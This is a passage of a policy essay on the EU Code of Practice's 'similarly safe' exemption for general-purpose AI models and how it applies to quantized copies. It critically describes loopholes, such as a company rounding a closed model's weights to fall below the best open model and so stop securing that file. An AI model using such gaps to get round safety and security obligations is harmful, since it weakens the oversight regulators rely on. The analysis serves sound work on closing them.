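The EU already has a lighter procedure based partly on before-and-after tests, in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose working groups Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, so it does not affect most people who publish conversions.

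A company compares its new model with a "safe reference model", separately for each systemic risk. The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions:

1. The company does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause harm.
2. On relevant lightweight benchmarks, all its scores are equal to or lower than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The company may disregard small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
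3. No known difference in design, behaviour or safeguards is likely to increase the risk materially.

*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk about the code, uses three Claude models of different sizes to explain the purpose. If Anthropic showed that the largest, Opus, was safe and gave Sonnet and Haiku similar safeguards, it would have much less to do for the two smaller models. The same reasoning would apply even more clearly to a quantized copy of Opus, since it would normally score slightly lower than the original.

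The code does not specify how many questions a benchmark needs. Its glossary mentions sufficiently large samples, statistical significance and statistical power as signs of a sound evaluation, but gives no numbers. The code also tells companies to allow a wide safety margin for measurement errors. The sensible reading is that a small test should make it harder for a company to qualify, whereas a rule exempting any statistically insignificant gain would make it easier.

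The other two conditions make up for some of the weaknesses of testing. If a company had made a model forget dangerous material, a rounded copy might pass every general benchmark even if rounding had weakened that safeguard. The company could reasonably foresee this risk from the experiments on unlearning, so it should also test the copy on the forgotten material.

Similarly safe models are only partly exempt. The company does not have to get independent outside evaluations, give outside researchers special access, update its report to the EU's AI Office every six months, or publish a summary. It still has to explain in the report why the model qualifies. This lighter oversight suits compressed models well.

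A newer model can serve as a reference only after a full risk assessment, which presumably stops a company from comparing each model with the last and adding a negligible gain each time. But a model that was on the market before the code appeared can qualify without one if the company knows it well and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

The code also exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. Each version of a model is compared separately, so a company with a closed model slightly better than the best open one could round its weights to 3 bits, find that the rounded version had dropped below the open model, and stop protecting that file. A thief might then recover much of the lost accuracy with a little fine-tuning.

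If a reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the company has six months to find another reference or carry out the assessments it skipped. That grace period may be reasonable for a smaller model with its own weights. But a quantized copy very probably has the same flaw as its parent, so a rule for compressed models should withdraw both exemptions at once.
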